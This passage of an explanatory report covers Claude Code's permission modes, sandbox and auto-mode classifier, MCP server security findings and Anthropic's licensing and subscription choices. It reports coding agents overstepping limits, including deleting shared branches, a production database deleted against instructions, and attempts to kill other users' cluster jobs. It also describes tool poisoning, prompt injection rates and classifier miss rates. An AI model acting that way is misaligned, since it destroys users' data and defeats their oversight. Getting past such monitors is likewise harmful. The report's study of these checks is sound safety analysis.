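The sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. According to InfoQ (2026), it uses the operating system's controls, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, to allow writes inside the workspace and deny network access by default. This would block a command that uploads the project's code to a stranger's server, but not `git reset --hard`, which affects files inside the workspace. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux layer (Anthropic's documentation). Sandboxes can also fail, and Anthropic writes that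 many of its most surprising security failures have involved this kind of containment.

### What each mode leaves unchecked

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Anything the user approves without reading it |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, edits, and common file commands inside the project folder, including `rm` | Edits and deletions, until the user looks at the changes |
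| `plan` | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | Little during planning, but approving the plan can start auto mode |
| `auto` | Nearly everything, with the classifier reviewing most commands | Ordinary edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier misses |
| `dontAsk` | Only actions that need no approval or that a rule or hook approves; it refuses the rest | Anything that a careless allow rule matches |
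| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Everything except deny and ask rules and a few safeguards, such as the one for critical folders |

The command-line flag for the last mode is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. Recent versions let the user turn off even the prompt for deleting critical folders.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks later attempts to push code. But it rereads the conversation for that instruction at each check, so the limit, like other early instructions, can be lost in compaction.

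### What people approve

Anthropic has published two approval rates for permission prompts, 93% in its engineering post and 97% in August 2026. Neither post gives the number of prompts or users, or the dates covered, so the difference may reflect a change in users' behaviour or only in how approvals were counted. Nobody outside the company can check either figure. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful user would approve 97 prompts in 100 if 97 of them were for harmless commands.

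A better test is whether people refuse a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

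The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved. It missed 116, and testers refused only six of those (5%). Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to look closely than a programmer who sees a command aimed at their company's customer database. Anthropic also designed and paid for the experiment, and its post gives no examples of the dangerous commands.

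Independent evidence is thinner but also suggests that people approve many actions without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This measure is broad, since it would include a developer who inspects every command but often approves file reads without checking them. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The sample does not represent developers in general.

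Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues' data don't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

People say they want to be asked for permission. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) preferred to decide case by case, and the study cites earlier work in which participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" for most of them. The interviewees judged requests by their scope and setting, and were more willing to approve those that matched what they had asked the agent to do. People who prefer to be asked can still approve nearly everything once requests arrive by the dozen.

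### How long agents work alone

Many users had turned off permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, 62% of users had either used `bypassPermissions` mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Almost half of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which is close to allowing anything.

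Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The company interprets this as growing trust, but the two groups contain different people. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared on 18 February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

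Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed, instead of approving each action beforehand.

The most common reasons for interrupting Claude suggest a different sort of supervision, mostly concerned with the quality or pace of the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has begun to act, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

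Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, and the company concludes that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. This is some evidence that deployment can change without a change in frontier capability. But turns may also last longer because the work runs more slowly, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

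Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies build on Claude. It estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see any review that took place outside them.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the original classifier on three sets of actions. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, it missed 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

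The classifier runs a quick check that flags anything doubtful, then a slower one that reviews whatever was flagged. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second check removes most of those false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. A company more worried about accidents than interruptions could choose a different balance.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

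Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks for two weeks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Real sessions allow a more direct comparison of manual approval and auto mode. In May and June 2026 Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

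### How many harmful actions get through

Suppose agents attempt N actions that need review, a share h of them are harmful, and the check in use misses a share m of the harmful ones. Then N × h × m harmful actions run. In Manual mode, m is the share of harmful actions that the user approves, from haste or misunderstanding. In `bypassPermissions` mode, m is close to 1.

This example assumes that one in a thousand actions is harmful, or 100 out of 100,000. That rate is invented, but the other rates come from Anthropic's tests, except where the table gives an assumption.

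| Setting | Share missed | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions` | 100% | 100 |
| Manual, user like the average tester | 86.4% | 86 |
| Manual, user who approves one dangerous command in ten | 10% (assumed) | 10 |
| Auto mode, miss rate on the 52 real cases | 17% | 17 |
| Auto mode, miss rate on the testers' commands | 11% | 11 |
| Sandbox without exceptions, no other check | 50% (assumed) | 50 |
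| The same sandbox with auto mode (17%) | 8.5% | 8 or 9 |

Manual review is safer than auto mode only for someone who approves fewer than 17% of dangerous commands, or 11% by the other test. The average tester approved far more than that. Manual review would also show 100,000 prompts, while auto mode would wrongly block about 400 harmless actions.

The sandbox rows assume that 50 of the 100 harmful actions need something outside the project folder. If users can approve exceptions, and do so as readily as the testers did, only seven of those 50 are stopped and 93 harmful actions run. That is more than in Manual mode, because nobody reviews the commands inside the sandbox. A sandbox stops the most harmful actions when users can't easily approve exceptions, though it can still limit the damage from each accident.

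Auto mode also encourages people to let agents do more. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more sets of code changes. If they also run 25% more actions, the 17 harmful actions would become about 21. Agents would have to run about five times as many actions for auto mode to do as much harm as the average tester in Manual mode. The flagged sessions suggest a smaller gap, with about two and a half times as much serious harm under manual approval as under auto mode.

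### Agents that deleted data

In most of the accidents in Anthropic's internal log, an agent went too far while trying to help. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern it had made up, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, the agent tried to change the structure of the live database that customers depend on. In a third, which auto mode stopped, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 running units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs.

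The best-known public case involved a coding agent from another company, Replit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that the agent had deleted his production database even though he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, and the company responded by separating development databases from live ones, a limit that the agent could not ignore as it had ignored Lemkin's instruction.

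*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine even to a careful reader, but the script could do anything, including deleting files.

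The 80 cases are 28% of the reports, but this doesn't show that auto-approval makes accidents more likely, because there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permissions bypassed, so 28% may be roughly the share to expect if prompts made little difference. The comparison is loose, since the reports cover other agents and an earlier period.

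### How Codex and Gemini CLI differ

OpenAI relied on a sandbox by default before Anthropic relied on a classifier. By late 2025, Codex normally ran commands in a sandbox that confined writes to the project folder and cut off the network, and it asked the user when a command needed more access. Gemini CLI normally asked before edits and commands, much like Claude Code's Manual mode. Its sandbox was off by default but turned on automatically in YOLO mode, which approves everything. OpenAI and Google may have changed these settings since.

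Codex now also has written rules and a model that reviews requests for approval, and Barbaste and colleagues treat its safety system as the most complete among their eleven harnesses. Codex users can also choose Full Access, which is comparable to bypassing permissions. In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time in Full Access and 6% with the reviewing model on.

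The two companies' defaults fail in different ways. A sandboxed Codex can still damage the project it is working on without asking, but has trouble reaching anything else. Claude Code in auto mode without a sandbox can reach the whole computer if the classifier makes a mistake, though the classifier may stop it from damaging the project.

### Whether prompts train people to click yes

Critics of permission prompts argue that each harmless request makes people less attentive to the next, until the prompts protect nobody. The tester experiment supports this, as testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they approved roughly 83% even early on, so habit explains only a small part of the failure. Some of the decline may also be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are overrepresented in long sessions.

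Most of the testers' mistakes may have come from having to judge shell commands, which are harder to assess at a glance than plans in ordinary language. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the plan figure shows that users will disagree with the agent when they are asked infrequently and understand what is at stake.

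A sandbox could reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in the company's own use. That figure comes from employees of the company that built the tool, and it doesn't show whether accidents became less common. If the tester results apply, fewer prompts would at best make users as attentive as fresh ones, who still approve most dangerous commands. The stronger argument for a sandbox is that its limits don't depend on the user's attention. Developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

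Whether a classifier is an improvement depends on how carefully the user would otherwise review actions. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who bypassed permissions but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action, and they recommended against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. In August the company made it the default anyway, citing the tester experiment as evidence that few people review carefully. That is reasonable for the average user, and the August post still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But careful users who never look at the settings now have a check that may be weaker than their own review.

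The new default does not automatically apply to users who had switched off every check, though they have the most to gain from it. Anthropic left existing preferences in place and said users who had set a different default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch to auto mode.

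## Security in the protocol's specification and in the servers people run

Claude Code's permission checks govern only how Claude Code handles a tool call. An MCP server is usually someone else's program, so its safety also depends on how its author built it, who can reach it and whether it later changes. The protocol's rules on all three have become stricter since 2024, but many are optional, and developers are slow to update their servers.

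### What the first version left to developers

In the first edition of the Model Context Protocol specification, Anthropic warned that calling a tool amounts to running arbitrary code. It relied on applications to get the user's consent before calling a tool or giving a server any of the user's data.

From the start, the specification required servers to control access to their tools, but it gave developers no standard way to do so. Anthropic wrote that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and let each client and server agree on their own method. This mattered less at first because, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users ran servers on their own machines. But until March 2025, anyone who put a server on the web had to devise their own login method.

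Anthropic also recommended that applications show users what a tool is about to send, so that private data doesn't leak by accident. Many applications probably didn't follow this advice, since most of those in Majeed and colleagues' survey did not require approval before tool calls.

### Criticism and tighter authorization

MCP's first authorization framework, from March 2025, was optional. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) cites two reports of attacks on MCP from that April. Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Radosevich and Halloran demonstrated working exploits through models connected to MCP servers.

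The June 2025 revision dealt mainly with logins. Parecki (2025), a specialist in the OAuth standard, explained that MCP servers no longer had to authenticate users or issue access tokens, because a separate authorization server did both. This made it easier for companies to use their existing login systems.

Clients must name the server a token is for, a rule that came from a phishing problem someone raised in the protocol's GitHub repository. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives the example of a customer who searches the web for a server to manage travel plans and finds a fake one that looks legitimate.

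The maintainers also forbid token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the next service may then trust the token as if the server had checked it.

Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) lists explicit user consent before a client installs or runs a local server among the changes in the November 2025 revision. The revision also let servers ask for extra permissions as they need them and let organisations, instead of individual employees, decide which applications get access. For July 2026 the protocol's maintainers added a check on which authorization server sent a reply, which makes it harder to trick a client into using the wrong one.

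None of these changes would stop tool poisoning, because a server with a perfect login system can still have dishonest tool descriptions. The changes also protect users only once clients and servers adopt them. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (January 2026) said the June 2025 version was more widely implemented than the November one, and told developers to check which version their clients support.

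### How servers go wrong

A misleading tool description works because the model reads it as guidance on when and how to use the tool. Even if the tool's code is harmless, its description can lead the model to misuse a different tool. If a server is open to the network without a login, anyone who can reach it can use its tools with whatever access the owner gave the server.

Other weaknesses appear after installation. A server may become malicious after a user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with something the server's users already trust, such as its developer's account or a code package it depends on. The new code can then reach the user's files and passwords. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has separate threat categories for network isolation, missing integrity checks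 and supply-chain failures.

### The census of August 2026

Kraishan measured how common these weaknesses are in the official public registry, where anyone can publish a server under a name that applications look up. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for 31 suspicious patterns. The scanner flagged 11.1% of these servers for at least one high-severity problem.

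Pattern matching produces many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven types of weakness, and found that only 56% were real. The study then reduced the figure for each type by that type's false-alarm rate. For example, the scanner flagged 1,373 servers as open to the network without a login, and 30 of the 42 findings checked were real. The adjusted figure is 1,373 × 30/42, or about 981 servers, which is 6.8% of those scanned. Adding the other severe types brings the total to roughly 7.6%.

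| Weakness | Rule in the protocol | Share of scanned servers, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | Authorization is optional | 6.8% |
| Forwarding a caller's token | Forbidden | 0.5% |
| Running unchecked input as a command | Servers "MUST" validate inputs | 0.2% |
| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | A person "SHOULD" be able to deny the call | None found |

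The most common weakness is a missing login check, which the specification permits. The specification may not be the cause, since logins take work to add and Kraishan blames insecure defaults in the templates developers start from. The scanner also reads code without testing running servers, so some of the 981 servers may sit behind a company's own login system, where the missing check does little harm.

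The 7.6% estimate could still be too low. Kraishan also inspected 120 files that the scanner had passed and found a real problem in two of them, both cases of token forwarding. That is only 1.7% of files, but the average project had 19 scanned files. If those 120 files were typical, missed problems could affect more servers than the estimate includes, though two cases are too few to say how many more. One person did all the labelling, and the scan left out a third of the registry, including servers with no public code.

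The scan found no tool poisoning, but it could have missed some. It recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 projects, about a third of those it fetched, and could recognise malicious instructions only if they were openly worded. A server can also send an application a different description from the one in its published code. Still, overt poisoning of the kind researchers demonstrated in 2025 seems rare, and careless configuration is much more common.

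Users can't easily identify the safer servers. Kraishan found no meaningful correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of security findings. The most popular tenth of projects had the fewest severe findings, but the second least popular tenth had the most.

### How often servers change

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. The other 12,743 servers had only one version, so the figures are about 21% and 17% of the whole registry.

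Most silent changes were probably harmless. The most common kind was a rewritten description, which could be as minor as a corrected spelling mistake. The 370 servers that moved to a different web host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an application connected to the server can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

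Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a severe finding. Careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the findings.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots of 19,099 servers. About three-quarters of the servers never changed their entry. Of those listed at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9% changed their entry during that period and 3.3% changed their description.

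About 12% of servers change in a month, a third of the 36% that a daily rate of about 1.5% would produce if changes fell on servers at random. The figure is lower because the same servers change repeatedly, with the busiest 5% making 61% of the changes. New servers change most. Kraishan likewise found that half of the servers that ever changed did so on the day they were published, so a user who checks a server on its first day is checking it when it is least stable.

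Bharti disclosed that he runs a commercial service that scans MCP servers. He recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry, which is work that a scanning company sells. But he published most of the data, so others can recompute the main figures, and the slow rate of change makes constant rescanning look less urgent.

Neither study could detect the most important changes, because the registry records a description of at most 100 characters for the whole server but not the descriptions of its tools, which are what the model reads. A server can therefore become malicious without any change to its entry. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions, and that applications remember an approved server's host and packages and warn the user if they change. ChatGPT does part of this by saving a copy of an approved tool list,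 but a tool's code can change while its name and description stay the same.

### The dispute over the official SDKs

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described what it called a critical flaw in Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs). When an application starts a local server, the SDK runs whatever command is in the application's settings. In some applications, outsiders can influence those settings and so run commands on the computer hosting the application.

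OX, which sells security products, reported running commands on six companies' live services and getting a malicious test entry into nine of eleven MCP registries. It listed ten affected products, three of which had fixes available. It also named Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI among the vulnerable programming tools, but Windsurf, another code editor, was the only one in which an attack could succeed without any action by the user.

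OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs to run only approved commands or commands declared in advance, arguing that this one change would protect every product built on them. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record. The rest is OX's paraphrase, and Anthropic published no statement.

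The protocol's maintainers give similar reasoning in their security policy, which does not mention OX. A local server can already run any code because the user chose to run it, so the SDKs do not try to protect the client and server from each other. "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox," they write. Cantina, a security firm, also describes the feature as a way to launch programs, but notes that the project's own guidance calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing when a user sets up a local server.

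Anthropic has a good technical argument, since a launcher limited to approved programs would be of little use to people who write their own servers. An approved list is also easy to get wrong. One of OX's ten products already had one, and OX bypassed it. But OX is right that many developers did not realise what the setting could do. The SDKs could have made it harder to misuse, for instance by refusing commands from outside the application's own configuration unless the developer allowed them.

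OX's largest numbers, over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, overstate the danger. An application is at risk only if outsiders can influence its server settings, and download counts don't show how many applications allow that. The six live services and ten products are stronger evidence.

### Whether one protocol concentrates the risk

If 1,000 applications each have their own connector, and each connector has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, about ten applications will be vulnerable. If all 1,000 instead use the same library, also with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the expected number is still ten, but either all of them will be vulnerable or none will. An attacker who finds the shared flaw can use it against every application. Most MCP applications use an official SDK, so MCP is much closer to the second case.

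Sharing a protocol also makes many companies depend on one group's decision. In its answer to OX, Anthropic left each product's developers to protect their own users, and only three of the ten had done so when OX published its findings. Separate connectors would have had their own flaws, but one group's refusal to fix a flaw could not have affected all of them.

However, separate connectors need separate repairs. Someone has to notice the flaw in each one, and an obscure connector may never get a fix. Researchers have more reason to examine a library that thousands of applications use, so its chance of an undiscovered flaw is probably lower than 1%. When someone reports a flaw in one official SDK, the maintainers check whether the others share it and try to release the fixes together. Similarly, after someone raised the phishing problem, the maintainers wrote a single rule for every client.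 Without a standard, each company would have had to discover the problem for itself.

A fix still has to reach the people running the software. In August 2026 Kraishan found 308 servers that declared SSE, the connection method that the maintainers had replaced in March 2025. The registry has no records from before September 2025, so developers published these servers after SSE had been replaced. Before any correction for false alarms, 44% of the SSE servers had a severe finding, compared with 12% of the servers using the newer method.

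A shared protocol therefore probably speeds up repairs to the official code and rules, if the maintainers agree that something is wrong. It does much less about the most common weakness in the census, because each server's owner decides whether to require a login. The maintainers could reduce that weakness by following Kraishan's advice to make the templates safer, so that a new server accepts connections only from its own computer until its owner chooses otherwise. That would help new servers, but existing ones would stay open until their owners changed them.

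## Why Anthropic opened the protocol and kept Claude Code closed

The maintainers who could make those templates safer work on the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic transferred to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Any competitor may use and adapt it. Claude Code remains Anthropic's property, and nobody outside the company may modify it. Anthropic has commercial reasons for both decisions because it earns its money from its model.

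### What each licence permits

Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. A rival can write its own version without asking or paying Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves all rights to Claude Code. Under the terms in force in November 2026, another company may preinstall Claude Code in its product, but only in the form Anthropic publishes. It may not remove any sign-in method or resell Claude usage. Each user needs their own Claude subscription, API key or cloud account, and pays for usage directly. Claude Code can therefore run on other companies' platforms while every user remains a customer of Anthropic or of a cloud provider that sells Claude.

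The Agent SDK and the skills format fall between these extremes. Developers can build products on the Agent SDK, which shares Claude Code's core, but Anthropic tells them to use API keys and so pay by the token. The skills format is much closer to the protocol because it is an open standard, so a rival harness can read a skill without running Anthropic's software.

### Who controls the protocol now

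According to The Stack, the Agentic AI Foundation began when Block approached the Linux Foundation about a neutral home for its agent Goose, Anthropic wanted the same for MCP, and the two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI then joined with AGENTS.md, its format for project instructions.

The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, which mainly handles money. The Linux Foundation's *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers a similar fund for financial companies, says that fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for technical projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each pays $350,000 for a guaranteed board seat and full votes on key policy. Gold members pay $200,000 and share board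 seats. At those prices, the platinum members and the 18 founding gold members would have paid $6.4 million in total, about 5% of it from Anthropic.

Money buys less influence over the protocol itself. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks, that maintainers and steering committees make technical decisions, and that no member can steer a project alone. The Agentic AI Foundation has a technical committee with one representative from each platinum member, but its job is to set requirements for new projects and review proposals. When Anthropic announced the transfer, it wrote that MCP's own governance would "remain unchanged". The same people therefore kept running the project, and the transfer mainly changed who owned the name and paid the bills.

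Anthropic probably still has more influence than its one board seat in eight suggests, since its engineers created the protocol and the company promised to keep investing in it, but it can't take the protocol back. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services to chair its board in February and had 305 member organisations by 22 October.

Some programmers thought the transfer came too early. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes one who argued that a protocol barely a year old, with "so much turbulence", was not mature enough to support a foundation, and who doubted that it could bring in the income such foundations get from events and certificates. The July 2026 redesign, which broke compatibility, supports the concern about turbulence. The doubt about income now looks weaker, since the foundation runs conferences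 and, as ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026) reports, sells a $250 exam in MCP.

### What OpenAI and Google did with their harnesses

OpenAI also sells a model, yet it published the source code of Codex CLI. In the founding announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), OpenAI's Nick Cooper said the company had opened Codex CLI, the Agents SDK and other building blocks because it believed in shared protocols.

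Google also started with an open-source tool, Gemini CLI, which drew more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 6,000 accepted code changes in under a year. On 19 May 2026, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google was moving its users to Antigravity CLI, which FOSS Force (2026) describes as proprietary. They said users now wanted several agents working together and would be better served by one harness shared with Google's desktop application, but they gave no reason for closing the code.

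On 18 June Google stopped answering Gemini CLI requests from free users and from its Pro and Ultra subscribers. Business customers and anyone with a paid API key kept their access. Anyone can still adapt the published code, as Alibaba did, but those subscribers can no longer use it to run Google's models on their plans. A company that controls the model can decide who uses an open harness with it, and at what price, without changing the harness's licence.

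| Part | Owner | What outsiders may do, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Linux Foundation (trademarks) | Copy, change and sell it |
| Skills format | Open standard from Anthropic | Build harnesses that read it |
| Agent SDK | Anthropic | Build products on it, using API keys |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Run it unmodified, each user with their own account or key |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Copy and change the code |
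| Gemini CLI | Google | Copy and change the code, but Google's models require a business licence or paid key |
| Antigravity CLI | Google | Run it |

### What a model seller gains from free connectors

People buy more of a product when the things they use with it get cheaper. A model is worth more to a customer if it can reach their calendar, database and issue tracker, so model companies gain when connectors are free. Because every model company gains, this doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular paid to create the standard.

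Anthropic may have opened the protocol because shared connectors help a smaller company most. Suppose a connector costs a service's owner $20,000 to write and earns $1 for each user it reaches, and that ChatGPT would bring 100,000 users and Claude 10,000. (These figures are invented.) If each assistant needs its own format, the owner writes a connector for ChatGPT but not for Claude, where it would lose $10,000. If both use the same format, one server reaches all 110,000 users, and Claude gains a connector that ChatGPT would have had anyway. Once other people had written thousands of servers, OpenAI had a reason to accept the format too, because its own customers would otherwise go without them.

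The Linux Foundation gave The Stack a version of this explanation, saying the companies involved "want to make a market here". Anthropic's explanation was more modest. Mike Krieger, its chief product officer, said in the founding announcement that MCP began as a fix for a problem Anthropic's teams had, and that the foundation would keep the protocol neutral as it became critical infrastructure.

Claude Code is different because customers pay for the model through it. If it were open, a rival could take the product Anthropic had paid to develop and adapt it to a cheaper model. Programmers could then switch to that model and keep the commands, skills and habits they had learned.

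This reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI faces the same risk and still made Codex CLI open source. One difference is that OpenAI and Google were entering a market where Claude Code was already established. Open code is an easy way to win programmers' goodwill, which Anthropic needed less. This explanation fits all three companies, including Google's later retreat, but with only three cases, many other explanations could fit too.

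### Safety, secrecy and support

Anthropic doesn't explain the closed licence in its terms, so other motives have to be judged by how well they fit what it does.

Control over safety is the most sympathetic reason for keeping Claude Code closed. The permission rules and the classifier are in the harness, and anyone with an open version could remove them. But Anthropic sells the same models through its API to developers whose harnesses may have no such checks, and Claude Code users can bypass most of the checks in theirs. Anthropic's terms forbid any modification of the program, but the sign-in is the only part they specifically protect.

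Anthropic sometimes uses the harness to apply its policies. In October 2026 it added two sentences to Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5.5 to protect intellectual property by discouraging the model from recreating other people's video games. Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, confirmed the change in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026). Tom's Hardware expected that users could avoid the rule by running the same model in another harness, so a rule like this mostly affects people who have no reason to evade it.

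The work of supporting an open project is a weaker explanation. Reviewing 6,000 outside contributions, as Google did, takes a lot of engineers' time. But a company can publish its code and decline contributions, and Anthropic already does some of the support work through Claude Code's public page for bug reports. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) counted about 9,100 open reports there in July.

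Anthropic may also have wanted to protect a technical lead. The leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 provides some evidence about this, and a dispute over subscriptions that spring shows more about the commercial motive.

### The limits on other companies' harnesses

A Claude subscription costs a flat amount each month, while the API charges for every token. In early 2026 many people connected their subscriptions to OpenClaw, which can run around the clock. ifeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw. It reports that OpenClaw, OpenCode, Cline and similar tools stopped working with Claude accounts after Anthropic changed a setting on its servers. In February the company wrote in its documentation that using a subscription's login in any other product broke its terms. After protests it said nothing was changing, according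 to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*.

Anthropic explicitly cut off outside harnesses from its subscriptions on 4 April, less than a day after most users heard of the change. Subscriptions would still cover Claude Code and Anthropic's other products, but people who used those harnesses would have to pay for "extra usage". Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) noted that the harnesses could still use the models through the API. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, which would turn a $20 plan into a $1,000 bill.

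Anthropic attributed the change to capacity, saying that these tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems. That is believable, because if tokens bought through a subscription can cost a fiftieth of the API price, Anthropic could easily lose money on an agent that never stops. But the April rule depended on whose harness subscribers used, regardless of how much they used it, so someone who used OpenClaw for ten minutes lost the discount while someone who ran Claude Code all day kept it.

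In May Anthropic proposed a rule that fitted its stated reason better. It would give subscribers a separate monthly credit for automated use, including use through outside harnesses (VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026)). Zed (2026), whose code editor can run Claude Code, explained that the credit would also cover `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code from a script. So Anthropic was prepared to meter its own harness when no person was typing. The company suspended the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start and, according to ifeng, two hours after announcing that it had taken effect.

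Since then, Anthropic's treatment of subscribers has depended on how they connect to Claude. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed in October that the SDK and `claude -p` still draw on a subscriber's ordinary limits. By July, Pi, which signs in to Claude directly, was displaying a warning that Anthropic would bill its users by the token. Imitating Claude Code's instructions therefore no longer saved them money. Anthropic also does not allow developers to offer a Claude login inside their own products, though users can sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts.

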